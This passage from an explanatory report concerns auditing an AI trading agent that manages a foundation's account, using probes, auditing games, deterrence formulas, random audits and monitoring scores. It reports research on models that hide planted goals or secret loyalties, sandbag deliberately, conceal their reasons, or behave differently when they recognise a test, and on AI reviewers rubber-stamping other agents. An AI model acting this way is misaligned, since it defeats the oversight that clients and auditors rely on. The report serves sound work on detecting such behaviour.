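A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms step by step into an answer. An auditor with white-box access can record these numbers and look for familiar concepts in them. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from the activations. To investigate commissions, the auditor could give the agent hundreds of choices between two funds, with fund A paying the commission in half of them and fund B in the other half, and train a probe to tell the two cases apart.

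A probe is more informative when it fails. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could detect the user's politics in the model's internal representations, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of good answers. In practice, the auditor can test only some classifiers, and a more complex one might succeed where a simple probe fails.

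A successful probe shows that a model represents a fact, but the model may not act on it. For example, an AI agent told to disregard a commission has to represent the commission to follow that instruction. To test whether the commission affects the agent's choice of fund, the auditor would need to alter the relevant activations and see whether the choice changed. Probes can also find patterns that don't exist. If the model produces 4,000 activations at the point of decision and the auditor has only 400 cases, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only its accuracy on cases it has not seen is evidence of a real pattern.

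Some researchers try to reconstruct a model's whole computation. Casper and colleagues cite thorough reconstructions for simple tasks, but in 2024 they still described doing the same for larger tasks as an open challenge.

### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditors find a hidden motive by planting one. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, trentbrick and colleagues, 2025), this work began at Anthropic with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published earlier that year. That paper, by Marks and others, proposed auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a known flaw and auditors try to uncover it. Researchers can check the auditors' findings against the known flaw, which they can't do in a real audit. But human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts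 for a statistically meaningful comparison. Marks and colleagues therefore built AI agents to do the auditing, and the agents uncovered a model's hidden goal.

*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't reveal it when asked directly. The most effective tools for finding these behaviours used other models to write a wide variety of prompts, which requires only black-box access. The behaviours were easier to find when the researchers had planted them by training the model on made-up documents rather than on demonstrations.

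Examining model internals has also looked promising, but some of the evidence is weak. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models to find those that were deliberately underperforming. Several techniques, including probes, showed promise only in analysis after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming.

Knowing whom a hidden loyalty might serve helps an auditor find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box methods missed a narrow loyalty even when the auditors knew what triggered it, and did modestly better once the auditors knew whom it favoured. The foundation's auditor starts with a short list of suspects: the manager, its owners and its other clients.

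*Would this change your answer?* cautions that researchers plant such behaviours through narrow extra training, so it's unclear whether the same tools would work on behaviours that arise naturally. A bad habit that a trading agent learned from years of profit data would be an example of a naturally arising behaviour.

### When a simple model costs too much

Since all these explanations can mislead, the foundation might prefer to require a model simple enough to read. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when this is a good idea. In their theory, an agent builds a function that makes predictions, and a principal with different aims can understand only a summary of it, a linear regression of the predictions on a few variables. The principal can either allow only functions simple enough to check completely, or allow any function and set conditions on the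 summary. In the second case, the agent meets the conditions and does as it likes in everything the summary leaves out.

Let f_A be the agent's ideal function and f_P the principal's. Allowing the complex function is better for the principal if and only if

min_β E[(f_A − f_P − x′β)²] < min_γ E[(f_P − z′γ)²],

where x stands for the variables in the summary and z for those in the simple model. The left side is the part of the conflict that the summary fails to capture. The right side is the part of the principal's ideal that a simple model can't reproduce.

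Suppose the ideal amount to hold in each fund depends on dozens of facts, and the best rule that uses only three is typically wrong by $30,000 per fund. The manager's AI agent follows the ideal rule, except that it puts an extra $20,000 into each of the 30% of funds that pay a commission. If a summary of the agent's method includes commissions, it captures the whole conflict, and the foundation is clearly better off with the agent than with the simple rule. Even if the summary leaves commissions out, the error it misses is smaller than the simple rule's $30,000 error. But if the extra amount were $100,000 and the summary left commissions out, the foundation would be better off with the simple rule.

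The choice of variables for the summary therefore matters. Many explanation tools choose the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour. Suppose the agent buys $100,000 more of a fund if interest rates fell last month, which happens half the time, and another $100,000 more if the fund pays a commission, and that these two facts are independent. In units of ($100,000)², interest rates account for a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the commission for 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Such a tool, if limited to one variable, would report interest rates. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best summary instead uses the variables that best explain the difference between the two parties' ideals, so here it would report the commission.

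A test of the theory used about 300,000 credit files with 518 variables each, a lender's scoring model, and a regulator who wanted more equal outcomes between ethnic groups. With no constraint, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. Constraints on a general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and constraints on a summary aimed at group differences reduced it almost to zero. Predictions remained good in both cases. A very simple model predicted considerably worse and narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point.

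Simplicity can even create a conflict between a manager and a client who agree on the right decision in every case but care about different cases. A complex function can make the right decision in all of them, but with a simple one the manager has to compromise, and it may choose the compromise that suits its largest clients.

### The case for a model simple enough to inspect

The argument for auditing a complex model works only if the principal knows roughly where the conflict lies and can describe it with a few variables. The foundation can do this for commissions, but it would be much harder to do for a habit of taking hidden tail risk or an objective that nobody intended the model to learn. The theory also assumes that the principal can obtain an honest summary and enforce its conditions. A manager that knew the auditor was checking commissions could arrange to receive a different favour.

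A summary of a complex model is bound to be wrong in some cases. If it were right in every case, the manager could trade on the summary and discard the model. A simple rule such as "hold 60% shares and rebalance whenever they drift by five points" avoids this problem because anyone can read the rule itself and predict every trade it will make.

The strongest reason to consider a simpler method here is that it may sacrifice little performance. Complex models predicted loan repayment considerably better than very simple ones, but most of the AI agents in the tests of returns described earlier showed no reliable skill at choosing investments. In one of those tests, a conventional machine-learning model did slightly better than the best agent. Conventional machine-learning models can also be hard to interpret, but Proskauer considers closed commercial AI models inherently more opaque than traditional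 quantitative algorithms. Unless the manager has good evidence that its agent adds value, the foundation would lose little by asking for a simpler method.

The manager could also use a complex model for only part of the work. For example, the AI agent might read the news and score each company from 1 to 10, and a fixed formula would then convert the scores into trades and cap their size. The auditor could inspect the whole formula and use the harder tests mainly on the scores.

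### How much access an auditor needs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any AI audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system and works regardless of its internal design. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if the agent can't recognise a test and nobody has altered the system for the audit.

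Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. The results depend heavily on which of the many possible inputs the auditor thinks to test, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad decision, and can retrain a copy on a few examples to bring out behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues also describe outside-the-box access, which covers information about how people built and used the system.

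| Access | What the auditor gets | Possible use for the foundation | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Responses to chosen inputs | Constructed cases and attribution scores | The manager |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | Detecting a slight preference for one fund | The provider |
| White-box | Parameters and activations, and the ability to retrain a copy | Probes and searches for harmful inputs | The provider, unless the model is openly available |
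| Outside-the-box | Code, instructions, documents and internal test results | Finding favoured products and known faults | The manager, and the provider for training data |

An auditor who only counts choices needs thousands of runs to detect a four-point shift towards fund A, as calculated earlier. Even grey-box access that shows the probability of each choice might reduce this to a few runs, provided that the model answers without reasoning first.

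Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect trade secrets. The provider can run the auditor's analysis on its own computers without releasing the parameters, or the auditor can work at the provider's offices. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, which are standard in financial auditing, would apply in both cases.

For a $10 million account, outside-the-box access is probably the most valuable kind, and it takes little extra work because the manager already has most of the files. It would also have helped in the Schwab and AXA Rosenberg cases, where the evidence was already inside the firms. A provider is unlikely to open a commercial model's internals for one small client, but *AuditBench* gives some evidence that varied black-box tests can find a good deal without them.

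### What a plausible explanation supports

An explanation that reveals a conflict is much stronger evidence than one that reveals nothing. Suppose commissions influence 10% of the AI agent's fund purchases, and the agent mentions the commission in its reasoning text in 60% of those cases and never otherwise. If the text for a particular purchase doesn't mention the commission, the probability that it influenced the agent falls from 10% to 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4%. With the highest and lowest rates in Young's test, the probability would be 1% or 6%. If the auditor has only a written rationale, and the agent mentions such influences there 29% of the time, the probability is still 7%. These probabilities would be too low for an agent that had learned to hide its reasons.

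A plausible explanation with correct facts shows that someone could reasonably have made the trade, but not that the stated reason caused it or that no other reason contributed. The auditor can test the stated reason by turning it into a prediction. If the agent writes that it chose fund A for its low cost of 0.1% a year, it should switch to fund B when A's cost rises to 0.2%, above B's. If it keeps buying A, cost was not the deciding reason, and the auditor should rerun the case without the commission.

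## Deciding how often to audit and how to respond

Suppose a full audit of the foundation's account, covering records, trades, constructed cases and the manager's files, costs $30,000. If the manager's claim of 2% is true, the foundation can expect to keep roughly $90,000 a year after fees, so a yearly audit would use up a third of that. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking quality doesn't change the best payment share or the agent's choice of model, but can make hiring the agent pointless. The foundation needs a rule that costs less than auditing everything and still gives the manager a reason to be honest.

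### Which reports to inspect

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem, in which one party privately learns what an investment earned and the other can find out only through a costly audit. Suppose a firm borrows money and promises to repay $1 million from a project. The lender has no reason to audit unless the firm reports that it can't pay in full. An auditor then examines the books and the lender takes what is there, so the firm gains nothing by pretending to be short of money. Townsend proves, under certain assumptions, that the best fixed rule has this form, with a constant payment after good results and an audit whenever results fall below some level. Ordinary debt and insurance deductibles fit this pattern.

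Unlike the borrower, which gains by reporting too little, the foundation's manager gains by reporting too much, because its fee rises with the excess return. The foundation should therefore reverse the rule and audit good results most closely. It can't ignore other results completely, since a manager might report a terrible year as a mediocre one to keep the account.

Townsend also found that random audits can do better than his fixed rule. In his example, a firm caught hiding money loses everything. This penalty is more than enough to keep the firm honest, so the lender can skip some audits without tempting it to lie. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, find that in very general circumstances the optimal scheme uses random audits and rewards people whose reports turn out to be true.

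### The deterrence condition

Let g be the manager's gain from misconduct, p the probability of an inspection, and d the probability that an inspection detects the misconduct. If the auditor detects it, the manager forfeits g and pays a further penalty F. The expected gain from cheating is

(1 − p·d)·g − p·d·F,

which is zero or less if

p·d ≥ g / (g + F).

Suppose the manager invents a 2% excess return and collects a $40,000 performance fee. If F is $360,000, the right-hand side is 40/400, or 10%. If an inspection has a 50% chance of detecting the false return, p must be at least 20%. Auditing one year in five, chosen at random, costs an average of $6,000 a year, compared with $30,000 for auditing every year. At exactly 20% the manager neither gains nor loses by cheating, so the foundation should choose a slightly higher figure.

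The penalty can be losing the account instead of a fine. The account brings in about $90,000 a year in fees when the manager delivers 2%, so losing it for four years would cost the manager about $360,000 before expenses.

The quality of the audit matters as much as its frequency:

| Chance that an inspection detects the misconduct | Minimum chance of an inspection |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
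| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

If an audit detects less than 10% of misconduct, even auditing every year is not enough. An auditor who looks for hidden tail risk using only a few years of returns probably falls below that rate. A better audit can also be cheaper overall. One that costs $40,000 and detects 80% of misconduct is needed only one year in eight, at an average of $5,000 a year. Doubling the manager's share of gains would require more frequent audits, because it would double g and raise the minimum p from 20% to 36%.

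In principle, the foundation could raise the penalty and rarely audit. Gary Becker analyzed the choice of punishment and chance of detection together, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, and concluded that the best amount of crime is not zero because enforcement is costly. With a $40 million penalty, an inspection probability of 0.2% would satisfy the condition. But Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, rule out such schemes by assuming that nobody can pay more than they own, and a small manager would go bankrupt long before it paid $40 million. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to the harm.

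A huge penalty also doesn't reduce the expected cost of mistaken findings. If 5% of audits wrongly find misconduct, an honest manager's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × $360,000 = $3,600 a year under the smaller penalty and $4,000 under the larger one, which also carries a small chance of ruin. When heavy penalties are unavailable, an effective scheme typically requires extensive knowledge of the people under audit, according to *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025).

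Rewards can replace part of the penalty. In Border and Sobel's model, honest people get a rebate after an audit, so they prefer to be audited. If the foundation pays a reward R whenever an audit finds nothing wrong, the condition becomes p·d ≥ g / (g + F + R). With a reward of $100,000, p falls from 20% to 16%. The rewards cost the foundation an average of $16,000 a year, far more than it saves on audits. It could offset this cost by lowering the manager's fixed fee from $50,000 to $34,000, but a cautious manager might refuse to trade guaranteed pay for a chance at a reward.

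### Keeping the promise to audit

If the threat of an audit works, the manager behaves honestly and the audit finds nothing. The trustees may then wonder why they are spending $30,000 on it. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes this problem and adds that outsiders find it very hard to check whether a principal is following a random rule. A manager who suspects that the trustees will skip the audit has no reason to fear it. Di Porto uses Italian tax data to estimate what is lost when enforcers make their own decisions instead of committing to a policy in advance.

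*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) summarises one remedy, from work by Jost. In his best contract, the principal either carries out the inspection or pays its cost to the agent, so skipping it saves nothing. The foundation could get the same effect by paying $6,000 a year into a fund that the auditor controls. To show that the choice is random, the contract could name a public lottery draw and require an audit if the last digit drawn is 0 or 1. The draw should take place after the year being audited has ended, when the manager can no longer adjust its conduct.

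### Why deterrence may not reach the model

The deterrence condition applies to parties that want money, such as the manager and the provider. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, Ray (2025) assumes that AI agents also respond to rewards and penalties, and that supervising AI agents need their own incentives. A penalty could deter such agents. But the model that trades the foundation's account receives no fee, and its parameters usually stay the same until someone updates it. Fining the manager won't change which fund the model picks next week unless the manager changes the model or its instructions.

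For the model, the purpose of an inspection is to find faults and correct them. The right frequency then depends on how often faults arise and what they cost. Suppose a test costs C, faults appear n times a year, and each costs L a year until a test finds it. With a test every T years, a fault runs for T/2 on average, so the yearly cost is

C/T + n·L·T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C / (n·L)). If a set of constructed cases costs $2,000 to run, a fault appears every two years, and it costs $32,000 a year, the best interval is six months. Tests that miss some faults should be more frequent. A fixed timetable is fine for an accidental fault, but the auditor should still choose some dates at random in case the manager prepares the system for the test.

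### How much human review is enough

Between audits, the manager's staff may review some of the AI agent's orders. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates how many they need to check. If the agent gets a share s of its orders right, reviewers catch a share c of its errors, and the client requires a share q of correct orders, the reviewers must check at least

(q − s) / [(1 − s)·c]

of all orders. Suppose 97% of the agent's orders comply with the mandate, reviewers catch 80% of the rest, and the foundation requires 99%. The staff must then review 0.02 / 0.024, or 83%, of the orders. If the agent's own rate falls to 95%, they must review every order, and below 95% no amount of review is enough. The manager would then need a better agent or better reviewers.

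Azevedo also warns of what he calls masking, in which successful corrections hide a decline in the agent's performance. If the staff review everything, a fall in the agent's rate from 97% to 95% lowers the rate after correction only from 99.4% to 99%. The foundation would barely notice, although the agent is making two-thirds more errors. Any decision to give the agent more freedom should therefore depend on the logged orders as they were before correction.

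The same work estimates how long a system can run before someone has to intervene. In its simplest form, the estimate is the margin above the required quality divided by the rate of decline. With a margin of 0.4 percentage points and a decline of 0.1 points a month, the foundation would have four months on average. A few unusually long runs raise this average, so quality would usually fall below the required level sooner. Azevedo tested the theory mostly on simulated data, and it assumes that reviewers stay equally alert however much they read. The formula for the share of orders is simple arithmetic, but the manager has to measure s and c before using it.

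### Combining findings

An audit usually produces several weak findings rather than a single decisive one, and the auditor can combine them using likelihood ratios. A finding's likelihood ratio is its probability if the manager is unfaithful divided by its probability if the manager is faithful.

Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance of unfaithful conduct, which means odds of 1 to 19. Seven orders are missing from the log, which is four times as likely under unfaithful conduct. In a separate test, the AI agent favours funds that pay a commission, which is three times as likely. If the findings are independent, the odds become

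(1/19) × 4 × 3 = 12/19,

or a probability of 12/31, about 39%. This is enough to justify further investigation, but the manager is still more likely to be faithful than not.

The calculation goes wrong if the findings share a cause. Suppose the auditor instead finds that some bonds are overpriced and that the account reports too few small losses, again with ratios of 4 and 3. A faulty price list could produce both. The second ratio should then compare how likely the shortage of losses is under unfaithful and faithful conduct, given the overpricing. If those probabilities are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5, not 3, and the combined probability is 24%. If the second finding follows automatically from the first, it adds no evidence and the probability is 17%.

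A clean audit should lower the auditor's suspicion. If an audit detects half of all misconduct and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, which lowers a 5% probability of misconduct to 2.7%. The auditor should include every relevant test, because reporting only the alarms would make any manager look guilty.

The ratios are often rough judgements. If the true values of the first pair could be 2 to 6 for one ratio and 1.5 to 5 for the other, the answer could be anywhere from 14% to 61%. Testing copies of the system with planted faults would narrow this range.

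### Monitoring without a fixed end date

Continuous monitoring gives the foundation many more chances to raise a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied separately to each month's data, would wrongly flag a faithful manager at least once in 46% of years. Testing all the data so far each time raises fewer false alarms, because successive results overlap, but ten equally spaced tests still produce at least one about 19% of the time, and a false alarm is eventually certain if the testing never stops.

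An e-process solves this problem. It is a running score already used to detect substituted models and to test returns. If the manager keeps its promise, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks it.

Velasevic and colleagues describe a version that doesn't require the auditor to know how a bad provider would behave. If the promised average quality is s₀ and the auditor observes quality s, the score is multiplied by

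1 + λ·(s₀ − s),

where the auditor chooses the stake λ before seeing s. Suppose the manager promises that at least 95% of its decisions have a complete research file, and the auditor checks one random decision a week. With a stake of 3.16, each complete file multiplies the score by 0.84 and each incomplete one by 4. Three incomplete files in a row would take the score from 1 to 64. If only 80% of files were complete, the score would typically reach 20 after 20 to 30 checks, or about half a year.

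The auditor can keep a separate score for each duty and average the scores. The average is also an e-process, even if the same fault affects several duties. If two scores are 30 and 10, their average is 20, which is enough for an alarm. Multiplying them would give 300, but that would be safe only if the scores were suitably independent.

The October 2026 paper by Velasevic and colleagues is mainly about payment. A client who leaves after the first success can tempt a provider to use a cheap model, as described earlier, and so can one who leaves after the first failure. If the provider gets paid only when every task succeeds, a client who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to spend money on a good model. A flat subscription doesn't help, because the provider earns the same amount with either model.

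They prove which contract has the smallest maximum payment among those that make the good model worthwhile for the provider, whatever exit rule the client uses. It pays the provider a fixed sum if the results are at least as likely under the good model as under the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. For each exit rule, they divide the good model's extra cost by a measure of how different the two models' results look, and the fixed sum is the largest of these answers. In the earlier comparison of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rates differed by 11 percentage points, and a task cost about 27 with Opus and 8 with Sonnet. If the client leaves after one task, the payment must be at least 19/0.11, or about 173. That is more than six times the cost of the task with Opus, because one result is such weak evidence of which model produced it.

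This contract would also leave an honest provider that uses Opus for a single task unpaid 39% of the time. The client can limit this risk to 5% by promising to withhold payment only when the evidence against the provider reaches 20 to 1, but this requires a larger payment. The proof covers only one cheaper alternative at a time. In simulations, a contract that deterred one alternative sometimes failed to deter another that was both less accurate and more expensive. The method suits providers whose work the client can check quickly, but it can't reduce the time needed to measure investment skill.

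### Graded responses

A 39% suspicion warrants a response but doesn't justify dismissing the manager. The mandate should therefore set out several responses in advance, so that the trustees don't have to negotiate them during a crisis.

Suppose the suspected misconduct would cost the foundation $20,000 a month, whereas an honest manager would really deliver its 2%. The costs might be as follows:

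| Response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Cost of each month's delay if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Review 150 decisions instead of 30 | $2,400 once, at $20 a decision | Up to $20,000, because later steps wait for the evidence |
| Halve the trading limits | $6,000 a month in lost returns | $10,000 |
| Require human approval of every order | $6,000 a month in staff time, and slower trades | $16,000 if reviewers catch 80% of bad orders |
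| Return to an earlier model | $5,000 for new tests, and any improvement the newer model brought | $20,000 if the update caused the problem, otherwise nothing |
| Move to an index fund | $8,000 a month in lost returns, and $20,000 to move out and back | $20,000 |

Halving the limits costs almost as much as leaving because the foundation still pays the full fixed fee. It makes sense when the probability of misconduct times $10,000 exceeds the probability of innocence times $6,000, which means misconduct must be more than 37.5% likely. The two independent findings above would just justify it, but the two with a shared cause would not. For a two-month inquiry, moving to the index fund costs $36,000 if the suspicion is wrong and saves $40,000 if it is right, so the break-even probability is about 47%.

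The right response also depends on who is at fault. If the manager wrote instructions that favour its owners, returning to an earlier model won't help, and approval by the manager's own staff won't help much. The approver should then work for the foundation or be independent. Returning to an earlier model also requires that the model is still available and has passed its own audit, so the manager should arrange both before it installs an update.

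If the custodian can't confirm the assets or the manager has falsified a record, the foundation should skip the early steps and suspend the manager's authority to trade at once. It should also appoint someone to maintain the $500,000 reserve and correct any breaches of the limits, since leaving the account unattended is risky too.

### Events that should trigger an audit

Random audits are a defence against a manager who plans its misconduct, but they may miss the moment when a new fault appears. The mandate should also require a check after certain events:

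- The manager or provider changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its data.
- Shares fall by 10% within a month, or trading in the AI agent's usual investments becomes difficult.
- The agent's turnover doubles, its log has gaps, or a running score reaches 20.
- A key employee leaves, the manager's owners change, or a regulator takes action against the firm.
- The date or amount of the $500,000 payment changes.

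A model update should trigger the $2,000 set of constructed cases before the new version trades, but not necessarily the full $30,000 audit. Past clean results and the account's track record also deserve less weight after an update.

Market stress is on the list because good conduct in calm markets may not last. The CFA Institute post on self-driving portfolios cites research in which portfolios built with language models did well in stable markets and worse in volatile ones. It also cites studies in which AI reviewers tended to endorse other agents' work, particularly when they shared the same underlying model. Adding reviewers sped up agreement but did not make it more accurate. The post is an opinion piece that reports these studies second-hand, but they are still a good reason for the foundation to have a person or a different model do the check.

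The manager can predict these events and causes some of them. A manager audited only after updates could behave well for a month after each one, so these checks should supplement the random audits rather than replace them.

### When one model serves many clients

Suppose the manager uses the same AI agent for 200 clients, and each account has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about two accounts fail in a typical year. If the failures all come from a fault in the shared model, no accounts fail in most years, but in one year out of a hundred all 200 fail together. Both cases average two failures a year, and auditing a single client's account can't show which one applies. At AXA Rosenberg, one coding error affected 608 portfolios.

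Azevedo found a similar pattern in simulated systems whose parts relied on a common source. The shared source reduced average quality by less than 1%, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the 29% drop in quality when that source failed.

A failure shared by all the agents also weakens the foundation's remedies. If each of 200 clients loses $200,000, the manager owes $40 million. A manager with $5 million of capital and insurance could pay each client only $25,000. Having people approve every order might be impossible too. If each account places 20 orders a day and each order takes ten minutes to review, the manager would need more than 80 full-time reviewers. If all the agents sold the same shares at once, they could also push prices down before the foundation's order went through.

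The manager can reduce the risk by installing an update on a few accounts first and waiting several weeks before installing it on the rest. The software that enforces the limits should not depend on the same model, and the manager should rehearse its emergency plan for all clients at once. The foundation can ask how many accounts share its AI agent and require the manager to report any confirmed fault to every client within a day.

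Clients who share a model can pool their audit results. If 200 clients each pay for a review of 15 decisions, together they have 3,000. If that sample is varied enough and contains no failures, they could put the shared system's failure rate below about 0.1%, whereas one client's 15 decisions would only put it below 18%. A full audit of the shared parts would cost each client $150. Each client would still need its own check of the facts specific to its account, such as the foundation's payment date.
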